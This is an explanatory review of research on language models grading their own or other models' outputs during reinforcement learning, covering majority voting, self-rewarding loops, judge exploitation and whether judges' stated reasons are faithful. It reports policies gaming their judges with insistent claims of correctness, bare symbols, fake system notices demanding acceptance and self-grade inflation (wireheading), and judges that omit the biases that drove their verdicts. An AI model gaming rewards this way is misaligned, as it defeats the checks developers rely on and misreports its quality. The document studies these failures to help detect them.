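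Majority voting needs no judge. The policy answers the same question many times, and every response that ends in the most common answer earns the reward. This works for math problems but not for essays, because ten essays on the same topic have no most common answer. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that many general tasks have no suitable way to count votes.

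### The case for letting a model grade itself

Advocates argue that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. In the puzzle Countdown, a player might have to reach 19 from the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 7. The player may try several combinations before finding (7 × 3) − 2, but can check it with two operations. A model that solves such puzzles only occasionally may be able to identify its correct answers, and training can then make them more frequent.

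Meta's *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) popularized this loop. The model judged its own responses and was then trained on the resulting preferences with DPO. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, credit that work with significant benchmark gains. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) also had the model judge its own judgments, so that training could improve its judging as well as its responses.

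Simonds and colleagues used GRPO with a frozen copy of Qwen2.5-7B as the judge. The judge received only the final answer, so the policy couldn't add commentary to persuade it. With the best of four judge prompts, the policy's Countdown performance rose by about 20%, roughly as much as when a program checked the arithmetic.

In another experiment, the same model wrote practice integrals, solved them and graded its own solutions. Its score on the qualifying exam for MIT's Integration Bee rose 8% to 43%, just ahead of GPT-4o's 42%. The exam has only 20 questions, so even a gain of eight percentage points is less than two questions. The practice problems were also variants of exam questions, which makes the result weak evidence of a general improvement in integration.

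Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested a live judge on grade-school math. The policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote a solution and was then asked, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, about the same as for a policy trained with the answer key. A frozen copy of the judge worked about as well as the live one.

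Self-judging can also reward qualities that an answer key doesn't cover. Rentschler and Roberts trained one policy to match reference answers to reading questions, and gave a second policy an additional reward when it judged its own answer to be supported by the passage. On passages that contradict common knowledge, the first policy gave the passage's answer 61.8% of the time and the second 70.4%, up from 28.2% before training. The second policy did worse on ordinary reading questions, scoring 57.0% to the first policy's 62.1%.

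### Kimi K2's self-critique

Moonshot AI had Kimi K2, its 2025 open-weight model, judge its own responses during training on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) describes how one instance of the model wrote responses and another compared them in pairs against rubrics. Moonshot first taught the model to judge by training it on a mix of public and in-house preference data.

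The core rubrics covered general qualities such as clarity and relevance. Moonshot added prescriptive rubrics meant to prevent reward hacking and staff-written rubrics for particular kinds of prompts. It also checked separately for responses that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction, and reduced the reward for responses that exceeded a length limit, which discourages padding.

Moonshot also kept training the judge while the policy learned, using responses to prompts whose answers a program could verify. This regularly gives the judge feedback that doesn't depend on its own opinions. The method assumes that practice on checkable tasks also improves judgment of essays, but a model can get better at spotting wrong sums without getting better at spotting empty praise. Kimi K2's strong benchmark results don't show whether its judgment of essays improved, because they reflect its whole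 training process.

### Three judge prompts that failed

The Countdown result depended on the wording of the judge's prompt. Early in training, the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers with all four prompts. With three of them, the policy later learned to get wrong answers accepted, and its reward rose while its true performance declined. This did not happen with the fourth prompt, which was the most explicit.

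Simonds and colleagues repeatedly revised that prompt to reduce false positives, using a program that checked the arithmetic to identify which versions had failed. Without such a program, developers training a policy to write essays could try four reasonable judge prompts and have no reliable way to tell which one the policy was exploiting.

Stronger judges may need less careful prompts. When GPT-4o judged a different 7-billion-parameter policy's solutions to integrals, GPT-4o's verdicts stayed in line with correctness under various prompts. The policy's exam score rose from 50% to 67%, although GPT-4o scored only 42%. This supports the idea that a judge can check work it couldn't produce, but it is weak evidence about self-judging because GPT-4o and the policy were separate models.

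### A late collapse, and how a few known answers prevented it

Rentschler and Roberts trained a policy with a live judge, and it looked safe until they continued training well after accuracy levelled off. Accuracy then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic and repeated the final answer many times, or insisted that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The researchers attribute this to acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes.

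A further experiment averaged the rewards from four judges: the policy being trained and one frozen model each from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. Averaging reduces errors that differ between judges, but the policy had found phrases that most of them accepted.

Giving the judge the correct answer for a random share of the training problems worked better. With answers for 10% of problems, accuracy stayed stable in the extended run. With answers for 1%, or about one problem per update at a batch size of 96 prompts, it declined only slightly.

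The logarithmic reward may help explain why so few answers were enough. Suppose an honest solution gets a "Yes" probability of 0.90 without the answer key, and a wrong but insistent one gets 0.95. Insisting gains

$$\ln 0.95 - \ln 0.90 \approx 0.05.$$

If the judge has the answer key, it might give the wrong solution 0.001 and a correct one 0.95, so insisting on the wrong solution lowers the reward by about 6.9. With these illustrative numbers, insisting no longer raises the average reward once the judge has the key for about 0.8% of problems. But if the judge gives honest work only 0.60 when it lacks the key, insisting raises the reward by 0.46 on those problems, and the required share rises to about 6%. Harder tasks may therefore need known answers for a larger share of problems than grade-school math did.

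The training algorithm matters too. Rentschler and Roberts subtracted the group's average reward but didn't divide by the standard deviation, so a very low reward kept its full weight. Standard GRPO does divide by it, which would shrink that weight and give a rare problem with a known answer less influence.

### Why majority voting locks in the most common answer

Majority voting can reward a wrong answer, even though it uses no judge that the policy could exploit. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao et al., 2025) proves that majority voting drives a policy toward whichever answer it was already most likely to give.

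Let $y^*$ be the policy's most probable answer to a question. The proof assumes that $y^*$ also wins the vote, so it earns a reward of 1 and all other answers earn 0. A small training step with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the log-probability of $y^*$ by approximately

$$\ln \pi_{t+1}(y^*) - \ln \pi_t(y^*) \approx \eta\,\pi_t(y^*)\,\|\nabla \ln \pi_t(y^*)\|^2.$$

The other answers contribute nothing because their reward is zero. The right-hand side is never negative, so the log-probability keeps rising, but it can't exceed zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it reaches zero, which means the policy always gives $y^*$.

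That last step has a gap, since a quantity can keep rising without reaching its upper bound. The gap closes in the proof's simplified setting, where each answer has its own adjustable score. There the squared term is at least $(1-\pi_t(y^*))^2$, so the steps can't shrink to zero until the probability approaches 1. The argument doesn't depend on whether $y^*$ is correct.

In practice the preferred answer sometimes loses the vote. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out the average effect for a question with two possible answers and three votes. If the policy gives one answer with probability $p$, the average push on that answer's log-odds is proportional to

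$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

The push is +0.048 at $p = 0.6$ and −0.048 at $p = 0.4$. If the policy answers correctly 40% of the time, the correct answer still wins about 35% of votes, but training makes it less common on average.

Majority voting can still help when the policy's preferred answers are mostly right. Zhang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with majority voting, and it scored 67.8% on 500 competition problems, compared with 67.4% for one trained with GRPO and the answer key. The runs were short, with a single pass over the training data. He and colleagues found that rewards based on a model's own agreement or confidence consistently helped at first and then did harm. When the harm began depended mainly on the starting model, not on the details of the method.

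### Why more training problems can make voting collapse

The proof covers one question at a time, so it doesn't explain why policies trained with majority voting sometimes end up giving the same answer to every question. Ding starts from a finding by He and colleagues that training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently led to reward hacking with 512 or more.

Ding attributes this to problems sharing parameters. When there are many problems, parameters that mainly affect one problem receive only a small share of the updates, while parameters that shift all answers in the same direction, for example toward a particular number, receive updates from every problem. With more problems, the policy takes longer to settle on separate answers, which gives a shared bias more time to grow.

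In simulations of Ding's model, collapse began at roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 \ln(F_{\max}/F_0)}$$

problems, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared effect, $F_0$ is the push at the start of training and $F_{\max} \approx 0.096$ is the largest possible push. If the policy starts by giving its preferred answer to each problem 62% of the time, the threshold is about 490 problems for $\lambda = 0.1$ and 120 for $\lambda = 0.2$. A policy that starts out more than 79% sure of its answers doesn't collapse in this model.

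Ding also trained a small transformer. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back, which is good evidence for the mechanism. But the network collapsed more often than predicted from its initial state, so developers can't yet use the theory to choose a safe number of problems.

He and colleagues report preliminary evidence that a model that checks its answers, instead of counting them, keeps improving without this kind of collapse. The late failure in Rentschler and Roberts's experiments is a reason for caution, because their live judge also worked well for a long time.

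### When the policy learns to give itself a high grade

In the experiments described so far, training reinforced the policy's responses but not the grades. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained the policy to produce the grade as well as the response. Wireheading means tampering with the measurement of reward instead of doing the task.

They give a short proof that this should happen. Suppose the policy can always give itself the maximum grade of 1, while honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ on average. If future rewards count for a factor $\gamma$ less with each step, always claiming full marks is worth

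$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

A model that works honestly for one step and claims full marks from then on earns at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Claiming full marks from the first step earns at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$ more, so inflating the grade always gives the higher return. If honest work would earn 0.2, the model loses at least 0.8 for each step it works honestly.

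The researchers tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on single-digit arithmetic, movie-review sentiment and one-sentence news summaries. Each run lasted 500 rounds and used one of three rewards. Grade inflation in the table is the average self-grade minus the average task score, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Condition | Policy grades itself? | Reward | Grade inflation on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
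| Control | No | Task score | – |
| Honest | Yes | Task score | 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | Its own grade | 0.92 |

On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while its task score stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Grade inflation was much lower, about 0.20, on sentiment, where right and wrong are clearer. Mistral inflated its grades but still got 75% of the arithmetic right, so a policy can learn to do a task and to inflate its grades at the same time.

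The inflation of 0.55 in the Honest condition is hard to interpret because the task score for summaries was ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score low, so a fairly high self-grade is not always an overestimate. The comparison between the two conditions is more reliable, because they use the same grading prompt and differ only in whether the grade determines the reward.

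### Shared blind spots and drifting standards

A policy can exploit a separate judge too, but self-judging makes it more likely that the policy and the judge have the same gaps in knowledge. Suppose a policy gives dangerous advice on 20% of medical questions because of gaps in its knowledge of drug interactions. A separate judge that misses errors on an unrelated 20% of questions would overlook dangerous advice on only 4% of all questions, while a judge with the policy's own gaps could overlook it on the full 20%.

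The math experiments give little sign that this is a large problem. When Rentschler and Roberts replaced the self-judge with other small models, the choice of judge affected accuracy less than the choice of policy did. With the SmolLM3 and Gemma judges, accuracy peaked and then declined within a run of ordinary length. But a model can often catch its mistakes in grade-school math by redoing the work, which would not help it supply a medical fact it doesn't know.

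A live judge can also become more lenient during training. The clearest evidence comes from Africa and Ting, whose setup directly rewarded the judge for giving high grades. Most self-judging methods don't do this, so any drift could come only through the parameters that writing and grading share. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiments, live and frozen judges produced similar results, which suggests that this effect was small, at least before the collapse.

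A judge can accept more wrong answers as training proceeds even if the judge itself hasn't changed. In one of the integration experiments by Simonds and colleagues, the false-positive rate rose gradually even though the judge was frozen, so the change must have come from the policy's answers. Developers can check whether a live judge has changed by having it regrade a fixed set of flawed responses throughout training. If those grades rise, the judge has become more lenient.

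Freezing the judge prevents drift but leaves its blind spots in place. Simonds and colleagues think their frozen judge is probably why the policy stopped improving at 43% on the integration exam, and they suggest training the judge and policy together. Joint training could let the policy improve further, but it would also bring back the risk of drift.

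## Whether benchmark accuracy predicts resistance to exploitation

Among reasonably accurate reward models, benchmark scores are a poor guide to how good the trained policy will be or whether it will exploit its reward model. A very low score is still a good reason to reject a reward model. Tests on responses that the policy itself writes can be more useful than benchmarks, provided the tests cover flaws that are rare before training and could become common during it.

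### Early checks against trained policies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, built ten scalar reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each one took a turn as the gold model while the other nine served as imperfect substitutes. The researchers then measured how much of the possible improvement a policy kept when it trained with a substitute:

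$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}.$$

Here $J$ is the average gold score, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy trained with the substitute, and $\pi^*$ is the policy trained with the gold model itself. If training with the gold model raises the score from 2 to 6 and training with the substitute raises it only to 5, the ratio is 0.75.

The rank correlation between a substitute's accuracy on RewardBench and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-$n$ sampling and 0.61 for PPO (1 would mean identical rankings). Wen and colleagues call this relationship weak because policies trained with equally accurate reward models sometimes performed very differently.

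Independent random errors can't explain those differences. If a reward model's score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, and a share $s$ of any gain in its score is real, its accuracy on random pairs is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{s},$$

where $\pi$ is the number 3.14. An accuracy of 75% then means that half of the gain is real, and 90% accuracy means that about nine tenths is. Two equally accurate reward models should therefore do equally well. In the experiments, some gold scores barely fell as best-of-$n$ sampling selected from more responses, while others dropped noticeably at similar accuracy. Some reward models must have had errors that optimization could find more easily.

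Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, judged policies by human votes instead of a gold model. They trained policies with several reward models and put the policies on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare responses from two anonymous models. Among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies.

Their own benchmark includes a test for overoptimization that requires no policy training. A language model writes 32 responses to a prompt with a checkable answer, and the reward model selects the response it scores highest from the first one, the first two, and so on up to all 32. If the selected responses become less accurate as the number of options grows, the reward model is overrating wrong responses. This happened with many reward models on a coding benchmark. Wang cites several works on whether such measures predict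 training results, including *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025).

### Different benchmark scores, similar policies

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with a harder benchmark. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The researchers used each of 17 scalar reward models both to choose the best of 16 responses and to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before PPO. The best-of-16 column covers a different set of benchmarks, so scores should only be compared within a column.

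| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight from the policy's own model family | 55.5–68.5 | 51.2–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| A weaker one from the same family | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Three very weak ones from the same family | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two trained on a different set of preferences | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on a different model | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

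The eight reward models in the top row differ by 13 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them differ by only 1.2 points. The least accurate of the eight produced the best policy. The three reward models in the bottom row had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 responses, yet they barely improved the policy in training.

Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results. Accuracy therefore predicts how well a reward model chooses among responses from a fixed policy. For PPO, Malik and colleagues find that it also matters whether the reward model comes from the same model family as the policy. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

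This experiment doesn't test resistance to exploitation. PPO ran with a KL penalty, and the reported scores come from each run's best checkpoint, which leaves out any later collapse. The narrow range of scores after PPO could hide large differences in how exploitable the eight reward models are.

### How an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain why accuracy can fail to predict progress in training. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the size of a policy update also depends on how far apart they are. The relevant quantity is the reward variance,

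$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\left(r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}[r(x,y')]\right)^2\right],$$

which is low when the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses that policy $\pi$ is likely to write.

Suppose the policy gives one of two answers to the ibuprofen question, each half the time, and only one warns about bleeding. One reward model ranks every possible response correctly but gives the answer without the warning a reward of 0.50 and the answer with it 0.51. Another misranks many responses that the policy never writes but gives these two answers 0.2 and 0.8. The reward variances are 0.000025 and 0.09. If each answer has its own adjustable score in the policy, the push toward the safer answer is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. That is 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025 with the perfectly accurate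 reward model and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 with the other, 60 times stronger.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower bound is ten times higher.

They tested the theory with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and a scalar gold model. They trained some reward models on pairs generated by the policy and others on pairs generated by other models. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by compressing the gold model's scores without changing their order. All scores were on a common scale.

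| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mix | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold model | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed gold model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass over the data, the gain in gold score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. Combining variance with accuracy raised the correlation to 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of them built to demonstrate the effect, so their exact sizes mean little.

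GRPO would remove much of this effect because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which would make the two updates in the ibuprofen example equally strong. The main experiments used RLOO, a related algorithm that doesn't do this. Low variance can still matter under GRPO if a judge gives every response in a group the same grade, which leaves nothing to reinforce, or if random errors in the grades are larger than the real differences between responses.

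A reward model that hardly changes the policy will also look safe in a short run, even if it isn't resistant to exploitation. Razin and colleagues expect more accurate reward models to be harder to exploit in general, but they found that low accuracy on the policy's own responses tended to lead to reward hacking, even when accuracy on other models' responses was high. A benchmark made of other models' responses would rank the reward model in the table's third row well above the one in the first row.

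### Errors the policy rarely encounters

Accuracy also counts every misranked pair equally, although some errors do more damage than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) proves, for a simplified policy, that wrong rewards hardly affect training if the policy is very unlikely to write the responses that receive them. The guarantee weakens as training gets longer, because the probability that counts as "very unlikely" shrinks exponentially.

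Some reward model errors even help training. Suppose the policy often gives a vague warning to "be careful with other medicines" and only rarely explains the risk of bleeding. Training may settle on the vague answer because it scores above average and appears far more often. A reward model that scores the vague answer too low would count as inaccurate, but it could help the policy reach the better answer sooner.

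Shang and colleagues adjusted accuracy to give more weight to harmful errors. The adjusted measure usually predicted the quality of trained policies better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### Predicting the first exploit

Lyu and colleagues turned the idea that rare errors matter less into a forecast of which flaw a policy will exploit first. A policy can learn an exploit only if it sometimes writes the flawed response and the judge accepts it. They call the expected number of such rewards per training step the exposure,

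$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a,$$

where $N$ is the number of responses per step, $p$ is the share of the policy's responses with the flaw, and $a$ is the judge's false-positive rate for it.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on math problems, using 256 responses per step and the judge's verdict as the only reward. The judges had reference answers. Before training, the researchers measured $p$ and $a$ for 14 kinds of fake answer and recorded the exposures. The original policy almost never wrote such answers, so the researchers first added these answers to its fine-tuning data at different rates.

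Two runs with the same judge, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, show why both factors matter. Each run had two planted flaws.

| Run | Fake answer | Share of responses | Accepted by judge | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Says an advanced algorithm confirmed the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 |
| A | Says the answer is correct and can be proven | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 |
| B | Says the answer is correct and can be proven | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 |
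| B | Imitates a system notice demanding acceptance | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 |

In run A, the claim about an algorithm gives 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3 rewarded responses per step. The judge accepts the claim of a proof more often, but the policy rarely writes it. In run B, the policy writes the system notice more often, but the judge usually rejects it. In both runs, exploitation began at step 60 with the fake answer that had the higher exposure.

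Exploitation occurred in 12 of the main experiment's 36 runs. The first flaw that the policy exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, the highest false-positive rate in six, and the highest share of responses in two. The policy did not exploit any flaw with an exposure below 1.92.

Exposure also predicts roughly when exploitation will start. In the main runs, the starting step was about 280 divided by the exposure, as expected if the policy needs a fixed number of rewards to learn a trick. For run A, this gives a step in the low 80s, somewhat later than the actual start. In all six runs with two planted flaws, exploitation began earlier than the central estimate but within the range the researchers had recorded in advance.

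Lyu and colleagues then tested whether blocking a single flaw would help, in four repeated runs that each had a rule rejecting one kind of fake answer. Exposure predicted which flaw the policy would exploit first in three of the runs, while the false-positive rate did so in none. In two runs, the rule blocked the flaw that the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same flaw as before. In the other two, the rule blocked the flaw that the policy had exploited first, and the policy began exploiting another one only 10 or 20 steps later than exploitation had begun in the original run.

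Exposure doesn't predict what happens after the first exploit. In one run, the policy began exploiting "{" at step 40 and "Thought process:" at step 50, and the second had replaced the first by the end. Once nearly every response in a group contains the same trick, a different response gains only if the judge accepts it more often.

### Hard problems make exploits more rewarding

Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts. They compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, which the original policy had solved in five to seven of eight attempts. In the other five pairs, it exploited the judge on neither.

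GRPO explains why. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight responses, each accepted response gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

On a hard problem, a fake answer may be the only one of eight responses the judge accepts, which gives it an advantage of 2.47. On an easy problem where the judge accepts six of eight, the same fake answer gets 0.54. Both figures use a standard deviation computed by dividing by seven. Averaged over the first ten steps, accepted exploits received about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

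A policy also gains less from faking answers on easy problems, because judges accept more of its honest ones. The vulnerable judges accepted 61% to 67% of all responses to easy problems, so a fake answer that a judge accepts 61% of the time would usually lower the policy's reward. On hard problems, where they accepted 19% to 23%, the same fake answer would raise the reward substantially. Adjusting exposure for how often the judge accepts ordinary responses slightly improved the predictions.

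The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, which could also have contributed to the result. If difficulty is the main cause, a policy is most likely to learn an exploit on the problems where a developer most needs a good reward.

### Seven judges, nearly equal accuracy

Lyu and colleagues measured how often each of seven judges accepted the 14 fake answers on 471 math problems. They also measured the accuracy of six of the judges on 1,000 ordinary responses from the policy, half of which were correct. The table lists the main weaknesses of every judge except General-Verifier.

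| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary responses | Fake answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 98.7% | "Thought process:" 86%, "{" 69% |
| xVerify, 0.5B | 98.5% | None on more than 0.4% of problems |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, fine-tuned | 97.9% | "{" 63%, "Thought process:" 61% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 96.7% | Claim of a proof 90%, claim about an algorithm 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 93.3% | "Thought process:" 37%, "{" 13% |
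| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Not measured | "{" 85%, "Thought process:" 3% |

The top two judges are about equally accurate, but one accepts "Thought process:" as an answer on most problems, while the other accepts almost no fake answers. Fine-tuning made the DeepSeek judge more accurate and easier to exploit, as Huang and colleagues had found. General-Verifier had the highest accuracy, 98.8%. In one of its runs, exposure was 2.74, above the 1.92 threshold for forecasting exploitation, but the policy didn't exploit the judge. This was the only wrong forecast among the runs with new judges.

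The researchers measured how often each predictor ranked a flaw that a policy exploited above one that it didn't. Exposure did so 97% of the time, the false-positive rate 94%, the flaw's share of responses 85%, and static accuracy 38%, where guessing would give 50%. Static accuracy is at a disadvantage because a judge has only one accuracy score for all 14 flaws, and the 38% figure is based on four judges. The result shows that accuracy was not a useful predictor of exploitation here, but it doesn't show that accuracy makes judges easier to exploit.

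An even newer judge, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems, "True" on 0.4%, and no other fake answer. The researchers didn't train against it because the exposure would have been too low. The 14 fake answers all appeared in 2025 papers, though, and a larger policy might find others.

### Telling right from wrong in the policy's own answers

Wang's experiments seem to support the opposite conclusion, since better judges were harder to exploit. Before training, Wang measured each judge's AUC on the policy's solutions. AUC is the chance that the judge scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

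Wang then tracked how many more wrong solutions each judge accepted as training continued. If a judge accepts a share $F_0$ of wrong solutions at the start and $F$ later, the fooled fraction is

$$h = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}.$$

A judge whose acceptance rate for wrong solutions rises from 16% to 47% has a fooled fraction of 0.37. The next table shows five of the judges, all with the same 0.5-billion-parameter policy.

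| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong solutions accepted, start | Steps 101–150 | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 0.85 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 0.99 |

The rank correlation between AUC and the fooled fraction was −0.69 across all 12 combinations of judge and policy (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Larger judges did better within each model family, but three judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters from different families ranged from 0.37 to 0.85. Even the best judge ended up accepting about half of the wrong solutions. AUC was less strongly correlated with when exploitation began (0.51, with an interval that includes zero).

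Wang also asked whether the judge's own ability matters or only its lead over the policy. In one planned comparison, the fooled fraction reached one half 3.5 times sooner for the judge with the larger lead, which suggests that a large lead isn't enough to resist exploitation. But 12 combinations are too few to separate the effect of ability from that of the lead.

In a further test, Wang screened eight alternatives to AUC on the first eight combinations and chose one whose rank correlation with the fooled fraction was 0.95 in absolute value, compared with 0.76 for AUC. On three new judges, however, the chosen measure ordered only two of the three pairs correctly, while AUC ordered all three correctly. With so few judges, a random ranking would do as well as AUC one time in six. All the judges in these experiments were answer-only and had no reference answers, so the result may not carry over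 to reasoning judges.

### What a sample of responses can miss

The kind of exploit probably explains why accuracy was useful in one study but not in the other. The source of the test data can't explain it, because Wang, like Lyu and colleagues, measured judges on the policy's own responses. Wang's policies fooled their judges with fluent solutions that contained a wrong step. They were already writing such solutions before training, so an ordinary sample includes many of them. The policies that Lyu and colleagues trained used bare symbols and empty claims. Before the researchers planted such tricks, only 19 of 174,760 responses contained them. At that rate, a test of 1,000 responses has about a 90% chance of including none.

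This may also help explain a result from Wen and colleagues. They tested reward models on responses from the policy they were about to train, which should have made accuracy a better predictor. But accuracy's rank correlation with PPO results rose only from 0.61 to 0.65, and its correlation with best-of-$n$ results fell from 0.75 to 0.64. Their reward models differed in how many randomly chosen training labels were wrong, so errors may have been spread over all kinds of responses instead of concentrated in those the policy writes. A sample from the starting policy also can't include behavior that appears only later in training, such as the refusals that cite invented policies in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

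A developer can test for rare flaws separately by writing examples of each one and measuring how often the judge accepts them. The developer can then use the policy's probabilities to estimate how likely it is to write each flaw. Lyu and colleagues found that exposure predicted exploitation just as well when they used these probabilities as when they counted flaws in samples. Repeating the measurement during training would catch flaws that become more common, but only those the developer thought to include.

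For essays and advice, a judge usually gives a grade instead of accepting or rejecting, and a flaw such as self-praise may raise the grade only slightly. One could extend this approach by adding the flaw to a set of responses, measuring the average change in grade, and multiplying it by how often the policy produces the flaw. CHERRL's planted biases offer some support, because policies took longest to exploit self-praise, which was less common in good responses than in bad ones. But nobody has tested whether this measure predicts exploitation of a real judge on open-ended tasks.

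## Whether a judge's written reasons show what drove its score

Static accuracy is a poor indicator of exploitation, so developers might read a judge's written reasons instead. If a judge starts to reward responses for empty boasts, its reasons could expose the exploit early, but only if they reflect what produced the verdict. If a judge favors long responses but its reasons cite the responses' accuracy, a developer who trusts those reasons will look for the problem in the wrong place.

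The case for reasoning judges also rests partly on the assumption that a judge bases its verdict on the check it writes out. But writing out reasons can improve a verdict even if those reasons don't explain it. Removing the reasoning lowered the accuracy of Yu and colleagues' RewardAnything judge by eight points, which shows that the writing helped, but not that the stated reasons determined its verdicts.

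### How reasons can mislead

Suppose response A warns that taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding, while response B recommends taking ibuprofen with food. A judge might correctly prefer A but cite its friendly tone as the reason. That judge will probably choose wrongly when the dangerous answer is the friendlier one. Researchers can detect such faulty reasoning by comparing the judge's reasons with those people give.

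A judge might also choose A as soon as it has read both responses, then write whatever reasons support that choice. Researchers can test for this by editing or deleting the reasoning. If the judge still picks A after researchers replace its sentence about bleeding with a claim that A contains a dangerous error, the original sentence didn't determine the verdict.

The judge might instead prefer A because a note in the prompt attributes it to a pharmacist, yet write only about bleeding. Its reasons would then omit the bias that decided its preference. Researchers can test for this by planting a known bias and checking whether the reasons mention it.

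Evidence from editing judges' reasoning is scarce. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, cite work on when written reasoning guides a model's answer and when it only describes an answer already fixed, but that work is about language models in general. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) describes experiments that changed the internal activations of 41 judges. These changes could flip a verdict, but the paper doesn't establish that the judges had used those activations to reach their original verdicts.

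### A planted label, worked through

In the ibuprofen example, the prompt first attributes response A to a pharmacist and response B to an unknown source. The judge picks A and explains that it warns about bleeding. The researcher then swaps only the labels, and the judge picks B, praising its clear, practical steps. The swap changed the verdict, yet neither explanation mentions the labels. The first explanation would still score well when compared with human reasons, because it names the most important difference between the responses.

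Researchers can measure how much the labels shift a judge's verdicts over many pairs. If the judge picks the first response in 70 of 100 pairs when that response has the favored label, and in 40 when the second response has it, the shift is 30 percentage points.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran this test on six judges, using 100 pairs of stories and 100 pairs of answers to factual questions. One set of labels dated a response to either 1950 or 2025. On stories, the newer date shifted verdicts by 9 to 71 points, depending on the judge, and no judge mentioned the dates in more than 5% of its explanations. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had also found that judges often left such labels out of their explanations.

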